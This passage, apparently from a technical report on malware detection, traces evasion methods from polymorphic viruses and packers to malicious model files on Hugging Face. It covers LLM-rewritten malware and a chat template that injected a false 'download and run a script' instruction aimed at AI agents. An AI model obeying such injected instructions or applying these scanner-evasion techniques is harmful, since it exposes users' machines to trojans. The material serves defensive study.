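Antivirus firms wrote a separate detection program for each complex engine, which according to Nachenberg took days or months. These programs slowed the scanner, were prone to false positives, and did not work against the next engine. A later magazine test, *COMPARATIVE REVIEW*, found that InocuLAN 3.0 could detect MtE but caught only 12.6% of the polymorphic samples, compared with 97.4% of the standard ones.

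### Letting the virus decrypt itself

A polymorphic virus can change its decryptor endlessly, but the decryptor always has to restore the same body. Generic decryption takes advantage of this. Beaucamps credits the idea to Eugene Kaspersky in 1992, and by 1997 several antivirus firms had built it into their products. It works as follows:

1. The scanner loads the suspect program into an emulator, a simulated processor with its own simulated memory, where the program cannot harm the real computer.
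2. The emulator executes the program from its entry point. If the program is infected, this usually leads straight to the decryptor.
3. The decryptor restores the body of the virus in the simulated memory.
4. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the parts of memory that the program has changed for ordinary signatures.
5. If a signature matches, the scanner reports the virus by name. If not, a control module decides whether to continue.

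In the notepad example, line 7 reads "VIRUS instructions" after someone carries out the decryption step, whatever the key and however the step is worded. A single signature for those words therefore catches every copy.

The method left virus writers with more work than analysts. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on a mutation engine, but Nachenberg writes that an analyst could now add detection for the resulting virus within minutes or hours. False positives also became rarer, because the signature came from the body of the virus instead of a short decryptor.

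### When to stop emulating

Most files are clean, so the scanner has to stop emulating each one at some point, even though no virus has appeared. Nachenberg estimates that five minutes per program would be enough to catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but at that rate, scanning a computer with 10,000 programs would take 35 days. Emulating only the first 15 instructions of each program would be fast but could miss viruses whose decryptors had barely started.

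A fixed limit is therefore a poor rule. The control module can continue for longer when a program behaves like a decryptor, such as by repeatedly rewriting part of its own memory. It can also stop early. Ször and Ferrie describe negative detection, in which the scanner rules out a particular virus as soon as it finds an instruction that no copy of that virus contains. In 1997 antivirus researchers had not agreed on the best design, and Nachenberg compares their task to the halting problem of determining whether a program will ever finish, which Turing proved no program can always do.

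Some virus writers exploited this limit by putting do-nothing instructions in front of the decryption loop, so that the emulator would stop before it reached anything suspicious. Win95/Bistro, from October 2000, could place a block of useless code at its start that ran for millions of iterations. This delays the scanner much more than it delays the virus. If an emulator runs 100 times more slowly than the real processor, a one-second delay that the user of an infected program would hardly notice takes the emulator 100 seconds. The scanner can't spend that long on every file that starts with a long loop.

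Other viruses relied on differences between the emulator and a real PC. A decryptor could use instructions that worked on an older processor but not on the one the emulator imitated. Nachenberg notes that running every program on 20 simulated processors would have made the scanner unusably slow. Some viruses encrypted their body with a random key and did not store the key, so each copy had to find it by trial and error. Others spread only on certain days or when the computer had an internet connection, a problem that sandboxes later faced too.

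### Code with no constant body

Generic decryption works only if the virus's constant body is in memory at some point. Metamorphic viruses have no constant body, because they rewrite all of their code in each copy.

The simpler viruses of this kind only rearranged their code. The DOS virus BadBoy had eight routines that it could put in any order, giving 8! = 40,320 versions. Win32/Ghost, discovered in 2000, had ten routines and therefore 10! = 3,628,800 versions. The routines themselves did not change, so a single signature from inside one routine matches every version.

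Win95/Zperm, from the same year, inserted and removed jumps and do-nothing instructions throughout its code, and sometimes replaced an instruction with another that had the same effect. According to Ször and Ferrie, no signature could detect it in the file or in memory.

Win95/Zmist also hid its location. It took the host program apart, moved code aside to make room for itself, and rebuilt the program with corrected addresses. It didn't change the entry point, so a scanner that started there had no jump to follow. The drawback was that the virus never ran if the host didn't reach the place where it was hidden.

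Antivirus researchers still found things that these viruses could not easily change:

- **The order of the essential instructions.** Win95/Puron put jumps and useless instructions between its own instructions but always executed the latter in the same order. A scanner could skip the filler and check the order of what remained.
- **The shape of the infected file.** When Zmist encrypted itself, it made the host's data section at least 32 KB larger in memory than on disk. This was only a clue, because harmless programs compressed with a packer can look the same.
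- **Requests to the operating system.** ACG, a metamorphic DOS virus, rewrote its instructions but still had to ask DOS to do things. In one class of ACG viruses, two registers always held the same values at a particular request, so an emulator that stopped there could recognise the virus.

A virus's requests to DOS are the most useful comparison for model files, because a virus writer who rewrites every instruction still cannot change the operating system's interface.

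Metamorphic viruses remained rare. In *Metamorphic Virus*, Konstantinou (2008) found no real examples in circulation after Simile in 2002, and attributed this to the difficulty of writing a good metamorphic engine. Beaucamps adds that such viruses often had bugs that made them easy to detect. Large numbers of malicious files were each found on only one machine, which shows that malware was still changing. An attacker can use their own computer to make a new version for each victim. The malware then doesn't need to contain an engine, so analysts have none to study.

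### Can a scanner learn what decryptors look like?

Since nobody could list all possible decryptors, researchers also asked whether a statistical model could capture what they have in common. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) examined this for shellcode, short machine code that an attacker injects into a running program. The researchers used each of six polymorphic engines to disguise a piece of shellcode 10,000 times, then scored the variety of the decryptors on a scale where completely random bytes get 1.

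An engine called ADMmutate scored 0.91, close to random. CLET scored 0.63, and two of the four engines from Metasploit scored below 0.1. The researchers considered CLET about as good as ADMmutate at disguising the payload, but all of its decryptors contained the same nine bytes, which a scanner could have used as a signature.

Song and colleagues then looked beyond existing engines for ten-byte sequences that modify nearby code, as a decryptor does. Their program altered and recombined known decryptors, ran the results in an emulator, and used the ones that worked to generate more. After several weeks it had found about two million sequences and was still finding more. The bytes in these sequences were spread so evenly that a statistical model could have learned little from them.

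Song and colleagues concluded that self-modifying code fills the space of possible sequences, but their search can't establish that. Two million sequences are a tiny fraction of the 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible ten-byte sequences, and code can pass their test without being a complete decryptor. Still, the results suggest that a scanner trained on existing engines would have trouble with new ones. They recommended describing normal content instead, which is also the idea behind allowlists for pickle files.

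### Malware that uses language models to rewrite code

Source code is easier to vary than machine code. An early Windows virus, Win32/Apparition, carried its own source code. If it found a compiler on the infected computer, it added or removed junk code and compiled a new version of itself. Ször and Ferrie considered the method dangerous, especially on Linux, where compilers were commonly installed. A language model can go further by writing the same program in a different way.

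Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware built around this idea. One version prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. In another version, the developer had disabled the function that installed the new code. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's computer.

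Two later editions of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* cover more cases. The February 2026 edition describes HONESTCUE, and the May 2026 edition describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM.

| Malware | What the language model did | Status according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewrote the malware's own source code | Experimental |
| HONESTCUE | Wrote code that downloads and runs further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
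| PROMPTSTEAL | Wrote commands for collecting system information and documents | Used by Russian military hackers in Ukraine |
| CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM | Wrote harmless decoy code to hide the malicious part | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

None of the malware in use rewrote itself. PROMPTSTEAL requested new commands while it ran, but its own code stayed the same. The decoy code in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM is a modern version of the do-nothing instructions of the 1990s, and some of it was obvious. LONGSTREAM checked 32 times whether the computer was on daylight saving time. CANFAIL contained comments, apparently written by the language model, that marked certain blocks of code as unused.

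Malware that calls a language model while it runs also has new weaknesses. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google found PROMPTFLUX by searching files uploaded to VirusTotal for code that called Gemini. The malware could rewrite the rest of its code, but it still needed access to the model, and its prompt included an instruction to keep the access key in each new version. Google could also shut down the accounts involved. However, a call to a popular AI service is not suspicious in itself, because much legitimate software makes such calls.

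These reports probably understate how much attackers use language models to disguise malware. If an attacker has a model rewrite the malware before release, the file contains no call to the model and looks like any other new malware. Attackers may also care less about hiding when AI lets them work faster. In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that the hackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces.

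### What an attacker can vary in a pickle

Much of a malicious pickle is as easy to change as the body of an encrypted virus, but one part is not.

| Part of the pickle | How freely the attacker can vary it | Effect on a blocklist of callables |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, such as the order and number of harmless objects | Almost without limit | None, if the scanner reads every opcode |
| Text of the arguments, such as a script to run | Almost without limit | None, if the callable is on the list |
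| Encoding or encryption of the arguments | Freely, if something decodes them after loading starts | None, if the callable is on the list |
| Name of the callable | Only by switching to another callable on the victim's machine | The new name may not be on the list |

Even if its author buried the harmless 3+0j program among thousands of other instructions, the file would still have to contain the name `complex`, or the name of another callable that produces a complex number. Newer versions of the format can store that name as ordinary text, some distance from the instruction that imports it, so a scanner has to track the stack to tell which text is the name.

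The callable's name therefore plays the same part in a pickle as requests to DOS did in ACG. To get around a blocklist, an attacker has to find a different callable, much as Zperm replaced one instruction with another of equal effect. The attacker has far fewer options than a mutation engine, even if the 133 dangerous callables that Liu and colleagues confirmed are not a complete list. Blocking one callable stops every pickle that imports it by name, whereas a signature for a single MtE decryptor would have stopped almost nothing.

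An emulator for pickle opcodes would also avoid the worst of the stopping problem. Pickle opcodes can't loop, so the emulator reaches the end of the file after executing each one once, and an attacker can't delay it with a short block of code like Bistro's. The problem returns if the emulator follows a call into a Python function, which can loop indefinitely. A scanner with a blocklist doesn't have to follow calls to forbidden functions, because it can report the file based on the call alone. The decision is hard when a function is on neither a blocklist nor an allowlist.

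Chat templates give attackers more freedom than pickles do, because a template can contain loops and join pieces of text. It could therefore assemble a name that appears nowhere in the file. The argument that the name must be visible applies to pickles but not to every kind of code in a model file.

Unlike a virus, a malicious pickle on a hub does not normally copy itself into other models, so a scanner that misses 10% of malicious uploads doesn't face the steady build-up that worried Bontchev. But the attacker can privately run the engine that generates the variants and upload only the finished files. Defenders would never see the engine, so Stolz's plan of studying it to predict everything it can produce would fail.

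Known malicious models disguise themselves about as well as Cascade did. The three pickles from 2022 that HiddenLayer described disguised their payloads but not the name of the function they called. Attackers have had little reason to build anything like MtE for pickles, since researchers got past the scanners simply by choosing an unlisted callable or an unusual container.

Using language models to rewrite payloads is unlikely to change this, because a scanner that uses a blocklist of callables doesn't check the payload's text. Language models are more useful to both attackers and defenders for finding callables that the blocklists omit, as in the PickleCloak study.

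## Packing, compression and bytes the loader never reads

A polymorphic virus needs a mutation engine, but a packer can disguise any finished program. It compresses or encrypts the program and adds a routine that restores it in memory, so a signature for the original code doesn't match the file on disk.

### How a packer works

A simple packer, such as the widely used UPX, works like this:

1. The packer takes a finished program and compresses or encrypts its code.
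2. It writes a new program file that contains the result and a short unpacking routine, and makes that routine the entry point.
3. When somebody opens the new file, the unpacking routine runs first and restores the original code in memory.
4. The routine jumps to the original entry point, and the program runs as usual.

A signature for the unpacking routine would still match, but it would also match every harmless program packed with the same tool.

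Antivirus firms could use generic decryption against packers too, because a packed program restores itself in memory. *SoK* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015) states that nearly all antivirus products do this in some form. The method works best if the whole program is in memory at some moment and the scanner can tell when that is.

Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues sorted packers into six types by how difficult they make unpacking. They ran 685 samples made with off-the-shelf packers and 6,088 malware samples from 2007 to 2014 whose custom packers the usual identification tools had not recognised.

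| Type | What the packer does | Off-the-shelf | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Runs one unpacking routine, then starts the program | 25.3% | 7.3% |
| II | Runs several routines in a row, each of which unpacks the next | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| III | Jumps back and forth between routines, but finishes before the program starts | 51.4% | 65.6% |
| IV | Unpacks the whole program, but keeps running some of its own code alongside it | 12.6% | 13.8% |
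| V | Unpacks each part of the program only when the program needs it | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| VI | Does the same, but packs each part again after use | 1.8% | 0.2% |

With 99% of the custom packers, there was a moment when a scanner could have seen the whole program in memory, but that moment was hard to find. One program packed with ACProtect had 216 layers of code, each written into memory by another, and the original program was in the second layer. A scanner that examined only the last layer would have missed the malware in 14% of the custom samples.

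Packers that never reveal the whole program were available throughout these years, but few malware writers used them, and the mix of packer types hardly changed. These packers are harder to write and slow the program down. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues suggest that packers of middling complexity were already good enough against automatic scanners. Metamorphic viruses may have remained rare for a similar reason.

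### How much malware is packed

Estimates range from 58% to 98%, partly because researchers used different samples and definitions.

The lowest figure, 58%, is the share of malicious downloads that used an off-the-shelf packer. *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2020) points out that this figure leaves out custom packers, which another study found in 35% of packed malware. If both figures applied to the same malware, the total share packed would be 58 / 0.65, or about 89%.

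*WaveAtlas* (Calvet, Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, 2015) lists higher estimates of the share of malware that is packed. A 2006 estimate, made with tools that recognise packers by their signatures, was over 92%. A 2010 estimate, made by running 100,000 samples, was over 95%, but 56% of those samples belonged to a single malware family. The paper's own figure is 98%. Calvet and colleagues ran 100 samples from each of six families, chosen for their notoriety, and counted a sample as packed if it executed any code it had written into memory itself. This definition is broad, since some malware writes short pieces of code into memory for other reasons.

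Tools that identify packers by signature can be badly wrong. Mantovani and colleagues tested three of them on malware they had already run to see whether it unpacked anything. Detect It Easy found no known packer in any sample, which is plausible because most of the packed samples probably used custom packers. PEiD and Manalyze signatures matched 2% to 3% of the packed samples but 10% to 13% of the unpacked ones. These samples were unusually difficult because the researchers had selected malware that did not look packed, but any estimate based on such tools is still doubtful. Most malware probably uses a packer, but nobody has a reliable percentage.

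### Harmless programs that use packers

A scanner can't report every packed program, because legitimate software is packed too. Developers first used packers to save disk space, and software companies use them to make their products harder to copy or take apart. Armadillo, one of the few packers of the most complex type, is a commercial product for protecting legitimate software. Many installers are also compressed. In the sandbox database that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues used, installer tools accounted for 20% of the packed files from 2013.

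Harmless files are also much more common than malicious ones. Among files seen on only one machine, Li and colleagues found 80 harmless files for every malicious one. At that ratio, harmless packed files would outnumber malicious ones eight to one even if all of the malware and only a tenth of the harmless files used a packer.

### Measuring how random a file looks

Scanners often look for packing by measuring entropy, which is a number for how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. If p is the share of the file that a particular value takes up, the entropy is

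H = −Σ p log₂ p

added up over all the values that occur. The result is in bits per byte and lies between 0, when every byte is the same, and 8, when all 256 values are equally common. Two tiny files with the same four letters show the difference:

| File | Share of A, B, C and D | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AAAABBCD` | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 | 1.75 |
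| `ABCDABCD` | 1/4 each | 4 × (1/4 × 2) | 2 |

English text has an entropy of about 4.7. Mantovani and colleagues measured the code of 1,000 ordinary Windows programs and found an average of 6.2. Compression removes repetition and good encryption hides it, so both raise entropy to nearly 8. Several popular tools therefore treat entropy above 7.0 as a sign of packing.

A program can have high entropy without being packed, because it may contain compressed pictures or other data. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues began with 7,729 malware samples that had a section with entropy above 7, and only 79% of them unpacked any code when they ran. Some of the others may have failed to run properly.

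### Packing that keeps the entropy low

Entropy depends on how often each value occurs, not on the values themselves or their order. If a packer shifts every letter of `AAAABBCD` forward by one, it gets `BBBBCCDE`, which still has an entropy of 1.75. If it instead adds an A after every letter, it gets `AAAAAAAABABACADA`, which has an entropy of only 1.19. A packer can also write encrypted data in an alphabet of 64 characters, which limits the entropy to log₂ 64 = 6, however random the data is.

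Mantovani and colleagues measured how common these methods are. They collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs from VirusTotal in which the whole file, every section and any data appended to it had entropy below 7.0. They ran each program for up to 40 minutes and recorded whether it executed code it had written to memory, ignoring very short pieces. They then removed programs that had barely run, which left 46,295.

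Of these, 31.5% used a packer that kept the entropy low. About three quarters of the packed samples used XOR, which combines each byte with a byte of a key. A one-byte key always replaces a given byte value with the same other value, so the entropy stays the same. Raising the average entropy of ordinary program code to 7.0 took a key of about three bytes.

Another 11.6% of the programs did contain high-entropy data outside their sections, such as in the gap between the file's header and its first section. The entropy check failed because it did not measure these bytes separately. They made up only about 2.6% of a typical file, so they barely changed the average for the whole file.

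Of the malware programs with low entropy, 43% unpacked hidden code even though they had passed the check. Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that a program is not packed. A learned classifier that combined entropy with other features of the file could not determine whether a program was packed either.

### Why entropy tells even less about a model file

For model files, the check has the opposite problem, because harmless weights already look close to random. Older models usually store each weight in four bytes, or 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give the scale and 23 give the digits. In *EvilModel*, a study of hiding malware in weights, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) looked at 2,048 weights from one part of a model. All of them lay between −0.026 and 0.029, and about half were negative. In numbers like these, the byte with the sign and most of the scale takes only a few values, while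 the other three bytes vary almost freely.

As a rough calculation, suppose the first byte of each four-byte weight takes four values equally often and the other three bytes are completely random. Each of the four common values then makes up about 6.5% of the file, and each of the remaining 252 about 0.3%. The entropy is about 7.2 bits per byte, so a scanner with a threshold of 7.0 would report a harmless, uncompressed model as packed. Many models for home use store each weight in far fewer bits, which probably brings the entropy even closer to the maximum of 8.

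Small additions are also hard to detect in large model files. An 11 MB program takes up about 0.2% of a 5 GB model, too little to noticeably change the average. A scanner could measure small blocks separately, but a block of compressed malware would resemble the blocks of weights around it.

Entropy may still be useful for parts of a model file that should contain readable text, such as the metadata and the chat template. The scanner has to read the file's structure correctly before it can measure those parts.

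### When the scanner and the program read a file differently

Packing hides the malicious code by changing it. An attacker can also leave the code unchanged and alter the file around it, so that the scanner misreads the file but the victim's software opens it normally. Jana and Shmatikov (2012) studied two ways to do this in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*.

A scanner first has to work out a file's type. This can be hard because the first 254 bytes of a valid TAR archive, for example, can contain almost anything, including the opening bytes of another format. In what Jana and Shmatikov call a chameleon attack, the scanner mistakes the type and so looks for the wrong signatures. In their werewolf attack, the scanner gets the type right but misreads the structure, such as where a section starts or how long it is.

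"Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit" tested 36 antivirus scanners with five very simple viruses. To find weaknesses, the researchers wrote software that made small changes to a file's structure, then checked whether an ordinary program could still open the file and whether the scanners still recognised the virus. They found 45 attacks that worked against at least one scanner. Some disguised the file's type, and others exploited differences between how scanners and ordinary programs read the same file. Every scanner was vulnerable to both kinds, and one attack fooled 35 of the 36. Three also worked against Gmail's scanner, even though the researchers didn't know which product Google was using.

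The obvious solution, a scanner that reads files exactly as the target program does, is difficult to build, as Jana and Shmatikov explain. Many formats have incomplete specifications, and programs try to open damaged files instead of rejecting them. Programs also differ from each other and from one version to the next, so the scanner would have to copy the bugs of every program its users might have.

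Pickle files should be easier to scan because their opcodes cannot loop. But the containers around pickles vary as much as PC formats do, so the scanners in Liu and colleagues' tests missed most of the ways a pickle can be loaded.

### nullifAI: an unusual archive and a broken pickle

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported finding malicious files in two Hugging Face repositories that the hub's scanners had not marked as unsafe. It named the technique nullifAI. Each payload was a reverse shell that connected to a fixed address. The models did not imitate popular ones, so ReversingLabs thought somebody was probably testing the method.

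The files were in PyTorch's format, but their creator had compressed them as 7z archives instead of the usual ZIP. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. According to *Hugging Face*, a heise online news report on the case, PickleScan apparently did not recognise one file as a pickle, while ClamAV and Protect AI's scanner found no problem. The 7z format also hindered the attacker, because PyTorch's standard loading function could not open it and a victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first.

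The second trick did not have that drawback. The payload came at the start of the pickle, and the data after it was invalid. ReversingLabs tested PickleScan with two harmless files that each wrote a line of text to disk. One was valid, and the other had an extra byte just before the end that broke it. PickleScan warned about the valid file, but for the broken one it reported an error and no dangerous callable. When the researchers loaded the broken file, Python also stopped with an error, but only after writing the text.

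PickleScan and Python handled the damaged file differently because PickleScan checked that the whole file was valid before it looked for dangerous callables, while Python executes each opcode as it reads it. A damaged pickle therefore runs until the point of damage, unlike a damaged PC program, which often fails to start.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles. This kind of mismatch is much easier to repair than those in Jana and Shmatikov's study, because the scanner only has to collect callables in the order Python would reach them and keep those it has found when an error occurs. But Liu and colleagues' tests with malformed files showed that repairing one mismatch does not reveal the others.

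### Mir2k: a trojan behind the weights

In November 2026 an attacker used a part of a GGUF file that the loader does not read. The GGUF format cannot carry a pickle's import and call instructions. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five offered "uncensored" models or similar variants.

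A GGUF file starts with a header and metadata, followed by a table of its tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the model's weights) and then the tensors themselves. The table gives each tensor's starting position and length. Common loaders read those ranges and ignore anything after the last tensor, so extra data there doesn't affect the model or cause a warning.

Mir2k put a complete Windows program in that space in two models. In the first, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the second, the attacker compressed the program, removing the byte patterns that identify a Windows program. The program was a trojan called ollie that could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

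Loading the model did not start the trojan. The attacker used the chat template for that, changing it only after the models had been online for several days:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploaded the two models with the trojan inside and harmless templates |
| 26 | Mir2k replaced both templates, twice |
| 27 | Düzgün published the findings while the models were still online |
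| By 29 | Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories |

The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

This is a packer in separate pieces. The end of the file holds the packed program, a line of text in the template serves as the unpacking routine, and the user has to start it. Like the decryptor of an early encrypted virus, that line must stay readable for the attack to work, so a scanner can look for it. But a scan before 26 November would have found only the trojan. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) advises users to record the hash of the version they have checked and to check every new version again. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the model since it was checked, though not that the model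 is harmless.

If the user's message included the words "What is", the template in the three timdedid models added a false instruction to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that can run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The models contained no hidden program, and the attack could work only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to carry it out.

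### How many people were affected

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of these to Mir2k and 482 to timdedid. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) gives a later total of 2,807. The title of Düzgün's report mentions victims, but nobody has published a count of infected computers. One person can download a file several times, and most people who downloaded a Mir2k model may never have run the command.

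According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. The pickle scanners had no pickle to examine, but the antivirus result is more surprising, because Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that antivirus engines easily detect malware appended to pictures and documents. File size may be part of the explanation. KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits the virus scan to files under 2 GB, although in an earlier version of the page Hugging Face promised to scan every file, with no mention of a limit. One of the Mir2k models had nine billion weights, which take up 2.25 GB even at two bits each. If the limit applied, the hub's antivirus engine never examined that file.

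Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that detects these attacks, and so has some interest in making the threat look serious. But KIberblick has confirmed parts of the account. It verified that Hugging Face had disabled the repositories, and found that Ollama, another site for sharing models, still had a copy of a timdedid model with the hash given in the report. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar, whose public repository was then only two days old.

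The scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal, and 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup. No independent group has repeated it, and it may have missed other kinds of attack. Düzgün demonstrated two more hiding places in GGUF files in the lab, but none of the real malware used them.

### Refusing unused bytes

The part of the Mir2k attack that used the end of the file would not work with safetensors. Düzgün writes that the safetensors loader rejects a file if its declared tensors do not fill the data section exactly, so a program added at the end would cause a loading error.

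A scanner can apply the same rule to GGUF without recognising any malware. It reads the tensor table, calculates where the last tensor ends, and compares that position with the file size. This works even if the hidden program is compressed or encrypted. Gguf-radar can also rebuild a file without the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged.

Such a strict rule was less useful for antivirus scanners, because Windows programs can legitimately carry extra data at the end and read it while they run. Weights cannot read anything, so there is much less reason for a model file to contain data that the loader ignores. But the rule does not protect against a malicious chat template, which models in safetensors format can also have.

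### Hiding malware in the weights themselves

An attacker could also store the malware in the weights, which leaves no unused bytes. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with AlexNet, an image classifier they trained to recognise pictures of clothing. They replaced many of its weights with numbers that each contained three bytes of malware. A fixed fourth byte kept the numbers about as small as normal weights. They then retrained the rest of the model to recover some of the lost accuracy.

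In this way they hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB model while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. They uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, and none of the 58 antivirus engines flagged them. Each malware sample from this part of the study had triggered at least half of the engines when scanned on its own.

Small models had less room. When the researchers put 7.1 MB of malware into the 13.6 MB MobileNet without retraining it, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 0.1%. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) tested a simpler method, which overwrites only the least significant bits of every weight, and found that every model it covered could still hide a lot of data. Models that use fewer bits for each weight presumably have less room.

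Malware hidden like this cannot start itself. The loader treats weights as numbers and never runs them as instructions. The malware is also split into pieces, with other bytes between them. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that a separate program was already running on the victim's computer. That program had to know which weights to read, reassemble the bytes, check that they were complete and run the result.

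This greatly limits what the attacker gains, because someone who can already run a program on the victim's computer does not need a model to break in. The weights only provide a less noticeable way to deliver more malware. If the attacker puts the extracting code in a pickle instead, that code has to call Python functions, and a scanner can look for their names. The best place to detect the attack is therefore the code that extracts the malware from the weights.

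Defenders can also destroy the hidden malware without finding it. Wang and colleagues note that training the model further, removing unimportant weights or compressing it would change the stored bytes and damage the malware. Converting the model to fewer bits per weight would probably have the same effect. A model usually still works after small changes to all its weights. Antivirus firms never had this option with programs, because even a small random change to machine code can stop a program from working.

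## Judging code without running it

To catch harmful code before it runs, a scanner has to work out from the file alone what the code will do. This is called static analysis. Several theorems show that no method can always get the answer right. They don't show that detection is hopeless, though people sometimes quote them as if they did, and some of their assumptions don't hold for pickle files.

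### A program that contradicts its detector

The proof that no algorithm can detect every virus takes only a few lines. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that somebody had written a perfect detector D, which answers yes if a program is a virus and no if it is not. An attacker could then write a program P that does the following:

*If D answers yes about P, exit. Otherwise, infect another program.*

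If D labels P a virus, P exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D labels P clean, P infects another program, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way. The same argument applies to any other detector, so no detector can be perfect.

The proof rules out a detector that catches every virus, passes every harmless program and always finishes. A detector could still catch every virus by reporting every program. A scanner that may report some harmless programs can report anything it cannot fully analyse, including P, which few users would need.

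3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) points out that Cohen defined a virus by its ability to infect other programs, not by the harm it does. Malicious model files don't usually spread by themselves, but the proof doesn't depend on spreading. If P deletes a file instead of infecting a program, it contradicts a detector of file-deleting programs in the same way.

### A virus that no detector can catch without error

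Cohen also wrote that a suitable scanner could detect any particular virus, for example by looking for its first line.

*An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes an exception, a virus that calls a small routine before doing anything else and spreads only if the routine returns no. In the first copy, the routine always returns no. Whenever the virus spreads, it replaces the routine in the new copy with a random program.

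Suppose an antivirus firm analyses this virus and writes a detector for it. The random programs that the virus could produce include this detector. A copy containing the detector spreads only if the detector classifies that copy as uninfected, so the detector is wrong about it. The firm can't avoid this by studying the virus more closely.

Chess and White thought this would matter little in practice. The detector could report every program with the same structure, including those whose routine stops them from spreading. Reports of the latter would technically be false positives, but no user would object. They wrote that users need a scanner that finds every working copy and wrongly reports very few of the harmless programs people actually have.

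### When an exact answer would take too long

A limit on the length of a virus makes perfect detection possible in principle, because a virus of limited length has a finite number of versions. Spinellis (2003) showed that it can still take too long. His proof uses a virus that carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag. Each time the virus copies itself, it tries one combination of true and false in the formula, sets the flag to yes if the formula comes out true, and adds one to the counter. With the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", this happens:

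| Copy | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the new copy | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false | no | 1 |
| 2 | true | false | false | no | 2 |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes | 3 |
| 4 | true | true | false | yes | 4 |

Now suppose a scanner finds a file with the same code, the flag at yes and the counter at 4. The file can be a descendant of the original virus only if some combination makes the formula true. That is easy to check with two variables, but a formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A detector that was always right and always fast could therefore quickly determine whether any given formula of this kind can be made true. This is the satisfiability problem. It is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would also provide fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

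Spinellis also describes a simple solution: the scanner can make a single pass through each file and report any that contains the virus's copying code, regardless of the flag and the counter. It would wrongly report a file with the flag set to yes and a formula that can never be true, but hardly anyone would have such a file.

### Values that a scanner cannot work out

Attackers can also use hard problems to disguise ordinary code. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) did this with opaque constants, pieces of code that always produce the same value but make that value hard for a scanner to determine. As a simple example, the remainder when x² + x is divided by 2 is 0 for every whole number x, but a scanner without this rule has to allow for both 0 and 1.

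Moser and colleagues used two stronger versions. The first runs a loop 32 times and takes one of two paths each time, depending on a random number. The number of possible values doubles with each pass, up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion), before the last instructions force the result to the intended value. The second tests random values in a formula that can never be true, so the result is always 0. A scanner that doesn't run the code would have to prove that the formula has no solution to be certain of that result.

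A program uses constants to specify where to jump next, where its data is and which system functions to call. The researchers wrote a tool that replaced these with opaque constants and applied it to two versions of the MyDoom worm and one of the Klez worm. The Kaspersky and Ikarus scanners missed all three. The McAfee and AntiVir scanners missed one each, and caught the others only because their signatures included bytes from the worms' data, which the tool had not changed.

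A more advanced research detector also missed all three altered worms, though it had caught all the originals. It checked whether a program finds its own file and copies it elsewhere, regardless of the exact instructions, but the disguise hid which system functions the worms called. An attacker could tolerate the overhead. The simpler version of the disguise made Linux programs about 3.4 times as large on average, and processor-heavy programs took about 50% longer to run.

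Moser and colleagues described the second version as provably hard for any static analysis. Sheridan and Sherr, in *On Manufacturing Resilient Opaque Constructs Against Static Analysis*, objected that NP-completeness guarantees only that some formulas are hard, and the ones a program generates may be easy. They therefore generated random formulas with six clauses for every variable, where a clause is a condition such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". For these formulas, a standard kind of proof that no solution exists is exponentially long.

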